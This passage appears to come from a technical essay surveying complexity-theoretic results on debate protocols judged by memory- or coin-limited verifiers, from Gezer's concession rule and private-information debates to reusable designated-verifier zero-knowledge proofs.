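The step up to P relies on multihead automata, which have a fixed number of internal states, like the finite-state judge, but several reading heads on the question. Two heads are enough to recognize palindromes. Head A stays on the first symbol while head B runs to the end marker and moves back one symbol. The heads then cross the question in opposite directions, comparing symbols at each step, and the automaton rejects at the first mismatch.

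In an alternating automaton, one player chooses some of the moves and an opponent chooses the others. King proved in 1988 that these automata decide exactly the problems in P if the number of heads can vary from problem to problem.

The judge has only one head on the question, so the debaters run the automaton for it. At every step, the prover reports what each head reads. The prover chooses the moves at some steps and the refuter at others, much as they chose the ∃ and ∀ variables earlier. The judge works out the automaton's next state from these reports and choices. Before the run starts, the judge uses its coins to pick one of the automaton's heads. It then moves its own head as that head would move, and it rejects the claim if the prover's report for that head differs from what it sees.

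Suppose the prover claims that 0010 is a palindrome. The first and last symbols match, but then A reads 0 and B reads 1. To avoid rejection, the prover has to misreport A or B. It can lie about B alone for the rest of the run, and the judge misses the lie if it is tracking A. The judge is equally likely to track either head, so it catches the lie half the time. For k heads, the judge needs r = ⌈log₂ k⌉ coins and catches a liar with probability at least 2^−r. An honest prover with a true claim always passes.

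The judge draws its starting state at random and hides it, and that state includes which head the judge tracks. The judge's memory is too small to hold an automaton's whole configuration, but the judge can check any part of it without the prover knowing which part. If the prover knew which head the judge was tracking, it would lie about another one.

Demirci and colleagues cite a similar, earlier result by Condon about judges with more memory. If both debaters can see the coins of a judge with logarithmic memory, debate can decide only problems in NP. If the coins are private and the judge runs in polynomial time, the same amount of memory is enough for debate to decide every problem in PSPACE. When polynomial time is the judge's only limit, revealing the coins doesn't reduce what debate can decide.

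### When a judge that never decides counts as wrong

A lying prover can also try to prevent a verdict. In the palindrome example, it can keep reporting a 0 for head B and never report the end marker. A judge tracking B reaches the marker itself and rejects, but a judge tracking A waits on the first symbol forever because the prover never reports that B has reached the end.

How serious this is depends on the definition of error. Weak error on a false claim is the probability that the judge accepts it. Strong error is the probability that the judge fails to reject it, whether by accepting it or by running forever. The strong definition is the relevant one for someone who needs an answer.

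The judge can make weak error arbitrarily small by having the debaters repeat the whole run, with a new random head each time. A prover can prevent the second run by stalling in the first, but stalling never makes the judge accept. Repetition fails under the strong definition because a prover that escapes detection in the first run can make that run last forever, so the later runs never happen.

Demirci and colleagues partly remedied this by using a single run and having the judge sometimes reject without reading the debate. With four heads, the judge rejects at once with probability 3/8 and otherwise checks one run. Overall, it rejects a false claim with probability at least 17/32, so the strong error can be as high as 15/32, about 47 per cent. It also rejects a true claim with probability 3/8, however well the prover argues. This is only slightly better than tossing a coin, and their method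 offered no way to improve it with constant memory and a constant number of coins.

### Letting the refuter concede a round

Gezer (2026), in *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error*, removes the obstacle with a small change to the rules. The refuter may now concede a round. A debate has at most m rounds, and each one runs as follows:

1. The judge returns its head to the start of the question, restarts the automaton and secretly picks a head to track.
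2. At each step, the prover reports what every head reads and proposes a move. The refuter proposes a move or concedes.
3. The judge compares the report with what its own head reads. If they differ, it rejects the claim and the debate is over.
4. If they agree and the refuter has conceded, the prover wins the round.
5. Otherwise the judge carries out the move of whichever debater has the choice at that step. If the automaton accepts, the prover wins the round; if it rejects, the judge rejects the claim.

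The judge accepts the claim if the prover wins all m rounds.

The refuter concedes a round when the prover lies because, although both debaters can see the lie, the refuter cannot prove it to a judge who is looking at a different place in the question. If the judge took the refuter's word for it, a dishonest refuter could falsely accuse an honest prover. Conceding ends a simulation that the lie may have made endless, and the judge then starts a new round with a newly chosen head. The order of steps 3 and 4 matters because the judge must make its own check before it accepts the concession.

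For a true claim, an honest prover with a winning plan gives the judge no reason to reject, so the judge accepts with certainty. A concession only makes the prover win the round sooner. For a false claim, the refuter has a plan that makes the automaton reject as long as the reports are true. The prover must therefore lie in every round to win, and each lie has at least a fixed probability of being detected. Because every round ends, the overall chance of detection grows from round to round. Gezer's theorem is that for every problem in P and every ε > 0, there is a finite-state judge with a constant number of private coins that always accepts true claims, given an honest prover, and has a strong error of at most ε.

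The proof also needs a clock, since an automaton could run forever even with truthful reports. Gezer builds the clock from extra heads, whose positions work like the digits of a counter. Two heads on a question of 1,000 symbols can count to about a million. Adding the clock turns an automaton with k heads into one with 2k heads that stops in time proportional to at most n^k. The clock alone would not prevent stalling, because the prover also reports what the clock's heads read, and an undetected lie can stop the clock.

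### Seventy coins for an error of one per cent

An automaton that starts with k = 2 heads has four after Gezer adds the clock. The proof uses a general formula for the chance that a lie escapes in one round, which is at most

α = 1 − 1/(4k) = 7/8.

To bring the error down to ε = 0.01, the judge needs m = ⌈log_α ε⌉ = 35 rounds, since (7/8)³⁴ is about 0.0107 and (7/8)³⁵ is about 0.0093. Each round takes r = ⌈log₂ 4⌉ = 2 coin tosses, so the judge tosses at most 70 coins, regardless of the question's length.

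These figures are higher than necessary because the formula also has to cover numbers of heads that coins cannot choose evenly. For example, with six heads, three coins give eight outcomes, so two heads get two outcomes each and the other four get one. With four heads, two coins give each head a probability of exactly 1/4, and a lie goes undetected with probability at most 3/4. A direct calculation then gives 17 rounds and 34 coins. Sixteen rounds give an error of 0.01002, just above the target.

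The judge has to toss new coins in each round, because if it kept tracking the same head, it could miss the same lie every time. Its memory holds the round number, the number of the tracked head, the automaton's state and the debaters' latest messages, none of which takes more space for a longer question.

The judge must not make mistakes, however. It rejects as soon as a report differs from what it reads, so a single misreading can make it reject a true claim. If each round takes a million steps and the judge misreads one symbol in a million, independently each time, its probability of getting through 35 rounds with an honest prover is about e^−35, or less than one in a quadrillion. Gezer's theorem is about a judge with little memory and perfect attention, whereas a tired person may remember enough but misread some of the debate.

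The theorem also does not guarantee that every debate ends. An honest prover can end the debate on a true claim, and a refuter who follows Gezer's plan can end it on a false one, whatever the other side does. But if the prover lies undetected and the refuter does not concede, the judge may run forever. Gezer leaves open whether a judge of this kind could keep the probability of an endless run below ε for every pair of debaters, or even stop in every case. The concession rule requires both debaters to see every move, so it does not carry over directly to debates in which the refuter can hide some moves.

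### Logarithmic memory and the window check

A judge with logarithmic memory can count up to any fixed power of n, so it can enforce time limits without the refuter's help. If it can also toss coins freely, it can judge debates about any problem in PSPACE in polynomial time.

*Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness* (Demirci and Say, 2012) gives a simple protocol for this. The debaters simulate an alternating Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape, and the two sides choose its moves. The machine stops within t steps, where t is polynomial in n. After each step, the refuter writes out the machine's complete configuration, padded to exactly t symbols.

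The judge can count the symbols and check that the first configuration is correct. It cannot remember a whole configuration and compare it with the next, so it checks a narrow window. At the start of the run, it picks a random position k. In each configuration, it remembers symbols k, k + 1 and k + 2 and compares them with the same three places in the next configuration. A single step changes the tape only around the machine's head, so an illegal step shows up in at least one such window. If the judge sees an illegal step, it accepts the claim, because the refuter has cheated.

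On a false claim, the refuter can write everything truthfully and win with certainty. On a true claim, it has to falsify a step somewhere in each run, and the judge's window is in the right place to catch this with probability at least 1/t. Repeating the run ⌈ln(1/ε)⌉ · t times reduces the chance of wrongly rejecting a true claim to at most ε. For t = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the refuter writes 5,000 runs of a million symbols each, or five billion symbols in total, and the judge needs to remember only a few of them at a time, besides its counters. This judge errs only on true claims, whereas Gezer's errs only on false ones.

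This protocol uses polynomially many coins. Demirci and colleagues later reduced that to a logarithmic number with a different debate, about quantified formulas such as the earlier example:

∃x ∀y ∃z : (x ∨ y) ∧ (y ∨ ¬z) ∧ (¬y ∨ z).

The earlier way of debating such a formula requires the judge to remember every value. Here, the debaters instead make two passes, each time giving a value for every place where a variable occurs. The first pass goes variable by variable: x in clause 1, then y in clauses 1, 2 and 3, then z in clauses 2 and 3. The judge checks that each variable has the same value in every clause where it occurs. The second pass goes clause by clause, and the judge checks whether each clause is true.

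A debater could still cheat by changing a value between the two passes. To detect this, the judge treats each announcement as a number aᵢ and computes a "fingerprint" of everything a debater announced during a pass:

(a₁ + r)(a₂ + r) … (aₖ + r) mod p,

where p is a random prime and r is a random number below p. The order of multiplication makes no difference, so an honest debater's fingerprints from the two passes are equal. With r = 2 and p = 101, for instance, the announcements 3, 5 and 8 give 47 in any order, but changing the 8 to a 9 gives 82. If all the clauses came out true, the judge compares the prover's two fingerprints; if not, it compares the refuter's. A mismatch means that the other side wins.

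The judge needs to store only p, r and a few running products. For a formula with a million variables and four million three-part clauses, the prescribed range for p makes each of these numbers about 60 bits long, while a full list of the variables' values would take a million bits. Two different sets of announcements can have the same fingerprint, but for suitable p and r the probability of this is roughly proportional to 1/n. The judge finds suitable values with probability 3/4 and can repeat the debate to reduce the remaining error.

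### Remembering little and reading little

All of these judges read the debate from beginning to end. Other work lets the judge jump to any point in the transcript but limits how much it reads. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, proved that a polynomial-time judge with O(log n) coin flips can decide any problem in PSPACE by reading only a constant number of bits of the debate. Such judges cannot decide any problem outside PSPACE.

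Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* defines the model so that the prover can always get a true claim accepted. The judge rejects a false claim with at least some constant probability, which it can raise by checking more places. Because the judge reads only a constant number of bits, it could easily miss a lie hidden in a single bit of a long transcript, so the debaters must write in a redundant code. In Drucker's version, when the claim is false, the refuter can ensure that the transcript differs in a constant fraction of its bits from every transcript that would justify acceptance. The prover then adds a specially formatted proof that the transcript is acceptable, and the judge has a fair chance of finding an error by checking a few random bits of the transcript and the proof.

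Earlier constructions achieved something similar by making each debater restate all previous moves at every turn, which roughly squares the length of the debate. Drucker instead uses codes designed for two-way conversations over a noisy line. If a circuit of s gates computes the original judge's verdict, the new debate's length is only s times a power of log s.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues study the same question for a deterministic judge. They define the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits the judge must read to decide it correctly. Their cross-examination protocol, in which the refuter points to one wrong gate in the judge's own calculation, shows that O(log n) bits suffice for every problem in PSPACE. More generally, the problems that debate can settle with O(log n) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a fixed advice string of polynomial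 length for each input length.

The difference between a constant and a logarithmic number of bits comes partly from how the judge finds the place to look. Condon and colleagues' judge gets an address from its coins, while a deterministic judge has to read one that the refuter wrote. Condon and colleagues also count only bits of the debate, whereas debate query complexity includes bits of the question. Including them makes a logarithmic number unavoidable for any problem whose answer can depend on every bit of the question. If a judge reads ℓ bits and chooses each place based on the bits already read, there are fewer than 2^ℓ places it could ever look. To be able to reach every bit of an n-bit question, it therefore needs at least log₂ n reads, which is 20 for a million bits.

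Letting the judge flip coins reduces the number of those reads by at most about three if the judge may err up to a third of the time. The proof takes two questions that differ in one bit and have opposite answers, and builds a single transcript that fits both. The prover is arguing honestly if the transcript is about one question, and the refuter is if it is about the other. Only the differing bit distinguishes the two cases, so the judge has to read it.

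Proving that a problem in NP requires even log₂ n + 6 bits would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that every circuit for such a problem would need at least 8n gates, while the best lower bound proved for an explicit problem is about 5n.

Debate can therefore still reach PSPACE when the judge reads little of it. If P and PSPACE differ, debate is weaker when the judge remembers little, because a finite-state judge with a constant number of coins reaches only P. Cross-examination cannot help a judge who reads in order, because the judge has already passed the wrong gate by the time the refuter names it. The prover could write the values out again, but it could also change them, and the judge would need memory to notice. The window check and the fingerprints solve this problem for judges who cannot look back.

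For a human judge, a permanent, searchable transcript replaces much of the memory that these protocols have to use sparingly. It also gives the judge fewer chances to make a mistake. In the example above, Gezer's judge makes 35 million comparisons without error, while the judge in a cross-examination checks one gate.

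## A judge whose state one debater cannot see

Gezer's judge keeps its coins secret from both debaters. A judge's state can also be visible to only one debater, which happens when the refuter can send the judge messages that the prover cannot read.

### Messages that only the judge can read

Demirci and colleagues give the refuter two alphabets, one public and one private. The prover can read the public symbols but sees only a blank in place of each private one. The refuter sees everything the prover writes. The refuter may use both alphabets in a partial-information debate, but only the private one in a zero-information debate. *Probabilistic verifiers for asymmetric debates* compares the prover to a deaf debater, who learns what the opponent said only when the opponent writes it on a board.

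The prover must make the same move at any two points where it has seen the same public messages. In a zero-information debate, its side of the debate is therefore a script that depends only on the question. The earlier formula shows what this costs the prover:

∃x ∀y ∃z : (x ∨ y) ∧ (y ∨ ¬z) ∧ (¬y ∨ z)

The prover normally wins by copying y into z. If the refuter hides y, the prover has to choose z without seeing y, and it loses if y has the opposite value. The formula is still true and the judge still makes the same substitution, but the prover no longer has a strategy that always wins.

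The refuter has no winning plan either, because it must write y before it sees z. So when messages are secret, it may be that neither side has a winning plan. Demirci and colleagues therefore define soundness to require that, for every prover strategy on a false claim, some sequence of refuter messages defeats it. In effect, the refuter may know the prover's strategy in advance. Neither debater may choose moves at random.

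### Reif's private alternating machines

The model dates to 1979, when Reif gave the ∀ player of an alternating Turing machine a private tape and private states. The ∃ player's moves can neither depend on these nor change them. In a blind alternating machine, the ∀ player's moves also cannot change anything the ∃ player sees. Demirci and colleagues show that, with equal memory, private alternating machines decide the same problems as partial-information debates with a coinless judge, and blind ones decide the same problems as zero-information debates.

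The table gives the results for judges without a time limit. The results for coinless judges with hidden messages come from Reif and from Peterson and Reif, and the results for judges with coins come from Demirci and colleagues.

| Judge's memory | Private coins | Refuter hides nothing | Refuter may hide some messages | Refuter hides all messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | None | Regular languages | E | NSPACE(n) |
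| Constant | A constant number | P | EXPTIME | PSPACE |
| Logarithmic | None | P | EXPTIME | PSPACE |

NSPACE(n) contains the problems that a machine can solve with memory proportional to the question's length, n, if it can make lucky guesses. E contains the problems that can be solved in time 2^O(n), whereas EXPTIME also allows exponents such as n² or n³.

### A secret mark in the transcript

A simplified version of a construction by Demirci and colleagues shows how a judge with constant memory and no coins can decide languages that are not regular. The prover claims that a certain machine, whose tape is as long as the question, say 1,000 symbols, accepts the question. The prover writes out the whole tape after every step of the machine, and the refuter answers each symbol with a dummy symbol that the prover cannot read. At one point the refuter secretly writes a mark instead.

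The judge remembers the next three tape symbols. It then moves its reading head across the question, one cell for each symbol the prover writes, until it has counted 1,000. By then the prover has reached the same place in the next copy of the tape, and the judge compares the symbols there with the three it remembers. It rejects the claim if the machine could not have made that change and accepts otherwise. The refuter can instead ask the judge, also in secret, to check the first copy against the question. If the refuter asks for no check, the judge accepts once the prover's computation ends in acceptance. The tape includes a step counter, so a prover that writes forever must also make a false step.

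A prover with a false claim has to write a false step somewhere, and the refuter marks that place. Demirci and colleagues point out, for a related debate, that a prover who could see the mark would write a correct step there and make the refuter look like the liar.

The judge cannot look back, so the refuter has to place its mark before the prover writes the false step. If the prover could jump to the accepting state at a random point among a million steps, the refuter would catch it only about one time in a million. This calculation is not a published result, and it doesn't contradict the theorems, which exclude random strategies, but it shows how much they depend on the refuter being able to predict the prover.

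### Why the refuter must report the head readings

A finite-state judge that flips a constant number of coins again secretly tracks one head of a multihead automaton. The refuter's hidden choices move the heads, so the prover can no longer report what they read. The refuter reports the readings instead, and the judge accepts the claim if it catches a false report.

This reverses the errors. On a false claim, the refuter can report truthfully and win. On a true claim, it has to lie about at least one head, and a judge that chooses among four heads catches the lie with probability at least 1/4. Demirci and colleagues again raise that figure to 17/32 by having the judge sometimes decide without reading the debate, but this time it accepts the claim.

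The concessions Gezer introduced do not work here in the same form, because the prover would have to concede but sees neither the reports nor the heads' true positions. The refuter knows when a report is false but cannot be relied on to expose its own lie. Gezer calls this an information barrier. It blocks concessions that depend on detecting false readings, but whether concessions based on something else could work is an open question.

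Demirci and colleagues can achieve any error above zero for PSPACE and EXPTIME with a finite-state judge, but only by removing the limit on coins. The prover again writes out a computation, whose tape may now be much longer than the question. The refuter secretly marks symbol j in one copy of the tape and symbol k in the next. A dishonest refuter could make a correct step look false by choosing different positions, and the judge cannot count to j or k. It therefore tosses several sets of coins as it reads:

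- If all 4lj + l coins in one set, or all 4lk + l coins in another, come up heads, the judge accepts.
- Otherwise, if all 2l(j + k) coins in a third set come up heads, the judge compares the marked symbols.
- If neither happens, the debate continues.

The constant l controls the error. If j = k, a comparison needs l fewer heads than an acceptance, so a comparison is much more likely. If j and k differ, the smaller of the two acceptance sets has at least l fewer coins than the comparison set, so acceptance is much more likely. For l = 10, the right outcome is at least 256 times as likely as the wrong one at each pair of marks. But with j = k = 1,000, a comparison takes 40,000 heads in a row. The judge's expected running time is exponential in the length of the tape, so the protocol is only of theoretical interest.

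### Planning for every state the judge might be in

A prover that cannot read some of the messages cannot tell what state the judge is in. It can only track every state that fits the public messages and look for a move that works in all of them.

Demirci and colleagues use this to limit how long a debate needs to be. They again replace a judge with logarithmic memory and a constant number of coins by one deterministic judge for each outcome of the coins. These judges have C joint configurations, where C is polynomial in n. If both debaters see everything, a debate with more than C turns must repeat a joint configuration, which means the prover is making no progress, so polynomial length is enough. With hidden messages, the prover's position is a set of joint configurations. There are 2^C such sets, so the limit on the debate's length is exponential.

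A judge with logarithmic memory ordinarily could not count that far, but Peterson and Reif showed that blind and private alternating machines with s cells of memory can count to 2^(2^s). The judge can use their method to stop a debate that runs too long.

These sets also explain why hiding everything leads to PSPACE and hiding only some messages to EXPTIME. Writing down a set takes C bits, a polynomial amount of memory. In a zero-information debate, the prover's script determines how the set changes, so finding a winning script means finding a path through the sets, and polynomial memory is enough for that. In a partial-information debate, the refuter's public messages also affect the path, so the prover is playing a game with exponentially many positions, much like chess on an n-by-n board.

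### Secrecy under a time limit

If the judge's only limit is polynomial time, letting the refuter hide some messages does not make debate more powerful. Debate still decides PSPACE, whether or not the judge tosses coins. Demirci and colleagues prove this by adapting an idea of Peterson and Reif. The debaters first hold the public part of the debate, and the refuter writes "pass" in place of each secret message. After the prover's last move, the refuter openly fills in the gaps. Because the prover can no longer react, revealing the messages at this point has the same effect as keeping them secret.

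Hiding every message makes this judge weaker. The prover in effect writes its whole script before the refuter replies, so the debate has only two turns. Such a debate decides only the problems in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which most complexity theorists believe is smaller than PSPACE. Demirci and colleagues state this result for a judge without coins. It also holds with coins, by the standard argument that places randomised polynomial-time algorithms in the second level.

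In 2012, Demirci and Say stated that a judge with logarithmic memory, polynomial time and coins gives PSPACE for all three kinds of debate, but in a later paper with Yakaryılmaz, they claimed this only for complete- and partial-information debates. The original claim about zero-information debates would imply that PSPACE equals the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

Secret messages can replace coins for a judge with logarithmic memory and polynomial time. Without coins, such a judge decides only P if both debaters see every message, but PSPACE if the refuter can hide some messages from the prover. The proof starts from an interactive proof in which a judge tosses secret coins and questions a single prover. In the debate, the refuter secretly gives the judge the coin tosses and openly writes the questions the judge would have asked. The refuter will pick the tosses that are worst for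 the prover, so the honest prover must be able to win for every outcome. Every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof with this property.

If the debaters can see the coins, Condon's NP limit applies to such a judge. In the window check, for example, a refuter who knew which three symbols the judge was watching would put its false step elsewhere. Private coins give PSPACE instead, and Demirci and Say call this contrast strong evidence that privacy helps. It is not a proof, because nobody has shown that NP and PSPACE differ.

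### Refereed games

In a refereed game, a polynomial-time judge exchanges messages with both debaters, whereas the judges so far have only listened. Neither debater sees the judge's conversation with the other unless the judge passes it on. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, surveys what such games can decide. If the judge passes on every message, they decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, as in ordinary debate. If the judge keeps the conversations private and the debaters remember everything, they decide exactly those in EXPTIME. A silent judge with the same time limit cannot get beyond PSPACE even when the refuter hides messages, so any extra power must come from the judge's ability to ask questions in private.

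Feige and Kilian proved one of the two theorems behind the EXPTIME result in 1997, showing that refereed games with polynomially many rounds can decide every problem in EXPTIME. They also showed that one-round games decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. According to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, little was known about games with an intermediate number of rounds.

The upper limit comes from a method by Koller and Megiddo (1992). As *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) notes, it solves a two-player zero-sum game in time polynomial in the size of its game tree if both players have perfect recall, meaning that they never forget anything they knew. A refereed game lasts for polynomially many moves, so its tree has at most exponential size, and the method can work out who has the advantage in exponential time.

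Debaters in refereed games may randomise, which Feigenbaum considers essential to the framework. In the formula with y hidden, a prover who chooses z by tossing a coin wins half the time against any y. A refuter who chooses y the same way wins at least half the time against any prover. The game therefore has a value of 1/2, and neither side can guarantee a win. The judge needs a clearer result to tell true claims from false ones. In one version of the definition, the prover must be able to win with probability at least 2/3 if the claim is true, and the refuter must be able to keep that probability to at most 1/3 if the claim is false.

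### Debaters who forget

Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, study debaters with imperfect recall, who may forget their own earlier moves or what the judge told them. If only the prover forgets, refereed games decide exactly NEXP, the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof of at most exponential length that a machine can check in exponential time. If only the refuter forgets, the class is coNEXP, which is defined the same way for "no" answers.

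A forgetful prover is useful to the judge because it cannot tailor its answers to earlier ones. Suppose the judge asks for line 17 of an enormous proof and later for line 4,000. If the prover has forgotten the first question, that question cannot affect its second answer. The judge can then treat the answers as lines of a proof written in advance and check whether they agree. Questioning several provers separately has a similar effect. Demirci and colleagues cite a theorem by Babai and others that a polynomial-time judge can also decide NEXP by questioning several cooperating provers that cannot hear one another.

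### A debater who has watched the judge before

Suppose a judge carries state from one debate to the next, and the refuter has watched the earlier debates but the prover has not. None of these theorems covers that case directly, so I deduce the following from the definitions. The refuter knows the judge's starting state s, while the prover knows only a set S of possible states. To be sure of winning, the prover needs a single plan that works for every state in S. Any claim it can be sure of winning therefore belongs to L_s for every s in S. But the prover may be unable to guarantee a win on some claims that belong to all of these languages, because different states may require different plans.

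In the formula with y hidden, y could stand for a habit the judge has picked up. The judge may be persuaded only by figures (y = 1) after a series of debates about statistics, and only by a worked example (y = 0) after a different series. The prover has room for only one of the two, and z is its choice. If it knows the judge's history, it chooses the right one and wins, but if it doesn't and the two habits are equally likely, it loses half the time when defending a true claim. A refuter who took part in the earlier debates may have produced the habit, so the prover has to plan for the worst state in S instead of a typical one.

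When the claim is false, the prover's ignorance of the judge's state can protect the judge, but only if the judge accepts different lies in different states, as in head tracking. It does not protect the earlier judge, who is either strict or lenient. The prover can always make the moves that beat the lenient judge, because it would lose to the strict one whatever it did.

The classes grow because someone designs a new judge whose rule uses the secrecy, for example by comparing symbols at a secret mark, not because secrecy improves an existing judge. If the judge's rule stays the same, hiding messages from the prover only removes some of its plans, so the prover can be sure of winning the same claims or fewer, whether true or false. In a partial-information debate, the designer can also have the judge ignore the private messages, so the class never shrinks. That isn't possible in a zero-information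 debate, so total secrecy can weaken a polynomial-time judge.

Nobody designs a human judge's habits to exploit one debater's ignorance. Giving both debaters the full record of the judge's earlier debates removes the advantage if both can work out from it how the judge has changed. If the judge's starting state and deterministic update rule are known, the record determines the current state. For a human judge, the record may only narrow the possibilities, and a debater who predicts the judge better from it would still have an advantage.

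## A judge who carries a fixed rule or secret from one debate to the next

Gezer's judge secretly picks a new head to track in every round. A simpler judge might pick one of the automaton's four heads before the first debate and track it in every debate. But the prover sees the verdicts and can change its lies in later debates.

Suppose the prover has 100 false claims to defend. It starts by misreporting head 1 at the first step of every round. The refuter in Gezer's proof concedes a round as soon as it sees a false report, so the prover wins the round unless the judge is tracking head 1. With probability 3/4 the judge is tracking some other head, and the prover wins all 100 debates. Otherwise the judge rejects the first claim, and the prover learns that the judge is tracking head 1. It then misreports head 2 instead and wins the other 99 debates.

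Holding 17 rounds in each debate doesn't help if the head stays the same. If the judge picks a new head in each round, the same lie gets through a whole debate with probability (3/4)¹⁷, or about 0.75 per cent. On average, the prover then wins less than one of the 100 debates.

### A refuter who knows the habit

If the judge tracks the same head every round, conceding achieves little, because the next round gives the judge no new chance to catch the lie. Gezer points out that the refuter may also let a round continue after a false report. A refuter who knows which head the judge tracks could do this and then choose moves that force the prover to lie about that head too.

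Sometimes the refuter has no moves to choose, as with the two-head automaton for palindromes. If the judge always tracks head A, the prover can report that head B reads the same symbol as head A. Every comparison then succeeds, so the judge accepts any string as a palindrome.

Even with choices, a refuter can do only so much. Once both debaters know the tracked head, the lazy judge is in effect a constant-memory judge without coins. By the limit on such judges that Demirci and Say list, the claims that the prover can force it to accept form a regular language. This language includes every true claim, because an honest prover always passes. If the true claims do not themselves form a regular language, it must also include infinitely many false ones, since removing finitely many strings from a regular language leaves a regular language. No refuter can win a debate about any of those false claims.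 (This is an inference from the two papers, neither of which discusses a judge with a fixed head.)

### How long a secret lasts

A secret with four possible heads is very small, and a larger one may leave the prover only a tiny chance of guessing right. A "proof" here is everything the prover says in one attempt. Let ε be the highest probability that a false proof fools the judge when the prover fixes the proof before the judge draws the secret. The prover may also defend true claims badly on purpose to see the verdict. The bounds below come from elementary counting and are not published debate theorems.

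If the judge draws a new secret after every rejection, the prover sees only acceptances while any one secret is in use, so its submissions follow a list it could have written before the judge drew that secret. If the prover reaches the first false proof on this list, that proof fools the judge with probability at most ε, and otherwise the judge rejects it and replaces the secret. The prover therefore gets at most one such chance per secret, and t attempts use at most t secrets, so the probability that at least one false proof succeeds is at most tε. For 1,000 attempts and ε = 2⁻⁴⁰, this is about 9 in 10¹⁰. If the judge instead stops for good at the first rejection, the probability is at most ε.

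The bound gets worse if the judge keeps the same secret through k rejections and stops only at the next one. The prover can now choose its next submission according to where the rejections fell, and each pattern of verdicts may lead to a different false proof. Counting the patterns gives

P(some false proof succeeds) ≤ ε · [C(t − 1, 0) + C(t − 1, 1) + … + C(t − 1, k)],

where C(t − 1, i) is the number of ways to place i rejections among t − 1 attempts. For 1,000 attempts and ε = 2⁻⁴⁰:

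| The judge stops at the | Upper bound on the prover's chance |
|---|---|
| 1st rejection | 9 in 10¹³ |
| 2nd rejection | 9 in 10¹⁰ |
| 3rd rejection | 5 in 10⁷ |
| 4th rejection | 1.5 in 10,000 |
| 5th rejection | 4 per cent |
| 6th rejection | No guarantee |

If the judge never stops, the sum in the brackets is 2^(t−1), and the guarantee is gone by the 41st attempt.

Stopping at the first rejection is reasonable in a proof system where honest provers never fail. It is hardly an option in debate, where the judge ought to reject about half the claims if half of them are false. Drawing a new secret after each rejection helps only if ε is small, and for the judge with four heads ε is 3/4. A prover who finds a lie that works can repeat it forever without causing a rejection, so the judge keeps the same head. Over a long series, the expected number of debates this prover loses is 1/3, compared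 with 1/4 if the judge never changes heads. This judge therefore needs new coins after every debate, whatever the verdict.

### Reading a key from accept and reject

Cryptographers faced the same problem with proofs that only one verifier can check. A non-interactive zero-knowledge proof is a single message that convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the designated-verifier version, a trusted party publishes a common string and gives the verifier a secret key for checking proofs. Quach, Rothblum and Wichs (2019), in *Reusable Designated-Verifier NIZKs for all NP from CDH*, distinguish one-time schemes, which are sound for a single proof, from reusable schemes, which stay sound even if a dishonest prover submits many proofs and sees which ones the verifier accepts.

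In *New Constructions of Reusable Designated-Verifier NIZKs*, Lombardi, Quach and colleagues explain how a one-time scheme from 2006 fails when the verifier reuses its key. The scheme is based on a conversation in which the prover commits to some values, the verifier tosses a coin, and the prover gives one response for heads or another for tails. If the statement is true, the prover can respond correctly in either case, but if it is false, at most one of the two responses can be correct.

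The scheme turns the conversation into a single message by using n copies of it and publishing two encryption keys for each copy. The prover encrypts the "heads" response with one key and the "tails" response with the other. The verifier can decrypt only one response in each pair, and the prover doesn't know which. This has the same effect as a coin toss after the prover has committed, so a false proof passes all n copies with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ.

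The attack uses true statements. The prover writes a valid proof and spoils the "heads" response in the first copy. The verifier rejects exactly when it reads "heads" in that copy, so its decision reveals that part of the secret. The prover repeats this for each remaining copy. When n is 40, forty spoiled proofs reveal the whole secret, and the forty-first submission can be a proof of a false statement, made to fit that secret. This attack matches the general bound above, so the bound cannot be improved without assuming more about the scheme.

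Lombardi and colleagues fix the problem by giving each statement its own coin tosses. The verifier computes them from the statement with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. A prover can still discover the tosses for one true statement by spoiling proofs of it, but those tosses are useless for any other statement. A false statement has no valid proof to spoil, so each attempt to prove one is a single guess among 2ⁿ possibilities.

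This repair needs stronger encryption than the one-time scheme, for which public-key encryption is enough, because the verifier must now be able to decrypt different responses for different statements. Lombardi and colleagues therefore use attribute-based encryption, in which every ciphertext has a public label and a key opens only ciphertexts whose labels satisfy a certain function. Decryption results must also not reveal that function, because it contains the secret from which the verifier computes its tosses. They build such a scheme from public-key encryption and a second cipher that stays secure even when used to encrypt its own key.

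### Verdicts that the prover can predict

Quach and colleagues use a different idea, which comes from earlier work by Cramer and Shoup. Its basic form lets the verifier check one kind of statement. Let g and h be public elements of a mathematical group with a prime number q of elements. The statement is that two other elements, u and v, have the form u = gʳ and v = hʳ with the same r.

1. The verifier secretly draws two random numbers, x and y, and publishes gˣhʸ.
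2. An honest prover knows r and sends (gˣhʸ)ʳ.
3. The verifier accepts if this equals uˣvʸ.

If the claim is true, only one answer is acceptable, and anyone who knows r can compute it from public information. The judge is certain to reject any other answer, so a rejection reveals nothing about x and y. If the claim is false, all q possible answers are equally likely to be the acceptable one. The judge therefore accepts the prover's answer with probability only 1/q, and a rejection eliminates just one of the q possibilities.

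The prover can be rejected many times and still learn almost nothing about the secret, so it is better to count the verdicts that differ from a public prediction than to count rejections. Suppose every submission has such a prediction, and for each submission fixed in advance, the prediction is wrong with probability at most ε. As long as every prediction is correct, the prover's submissions follow a list it could have written beforehand. The probability of at least one wrong prediction in t attempts is therefore at most tε, however many of the verdicts are rejections. Since the prediction for a false claim is always rejection, the probability that the judge accepts any false claim in those attempts is also at most tε.

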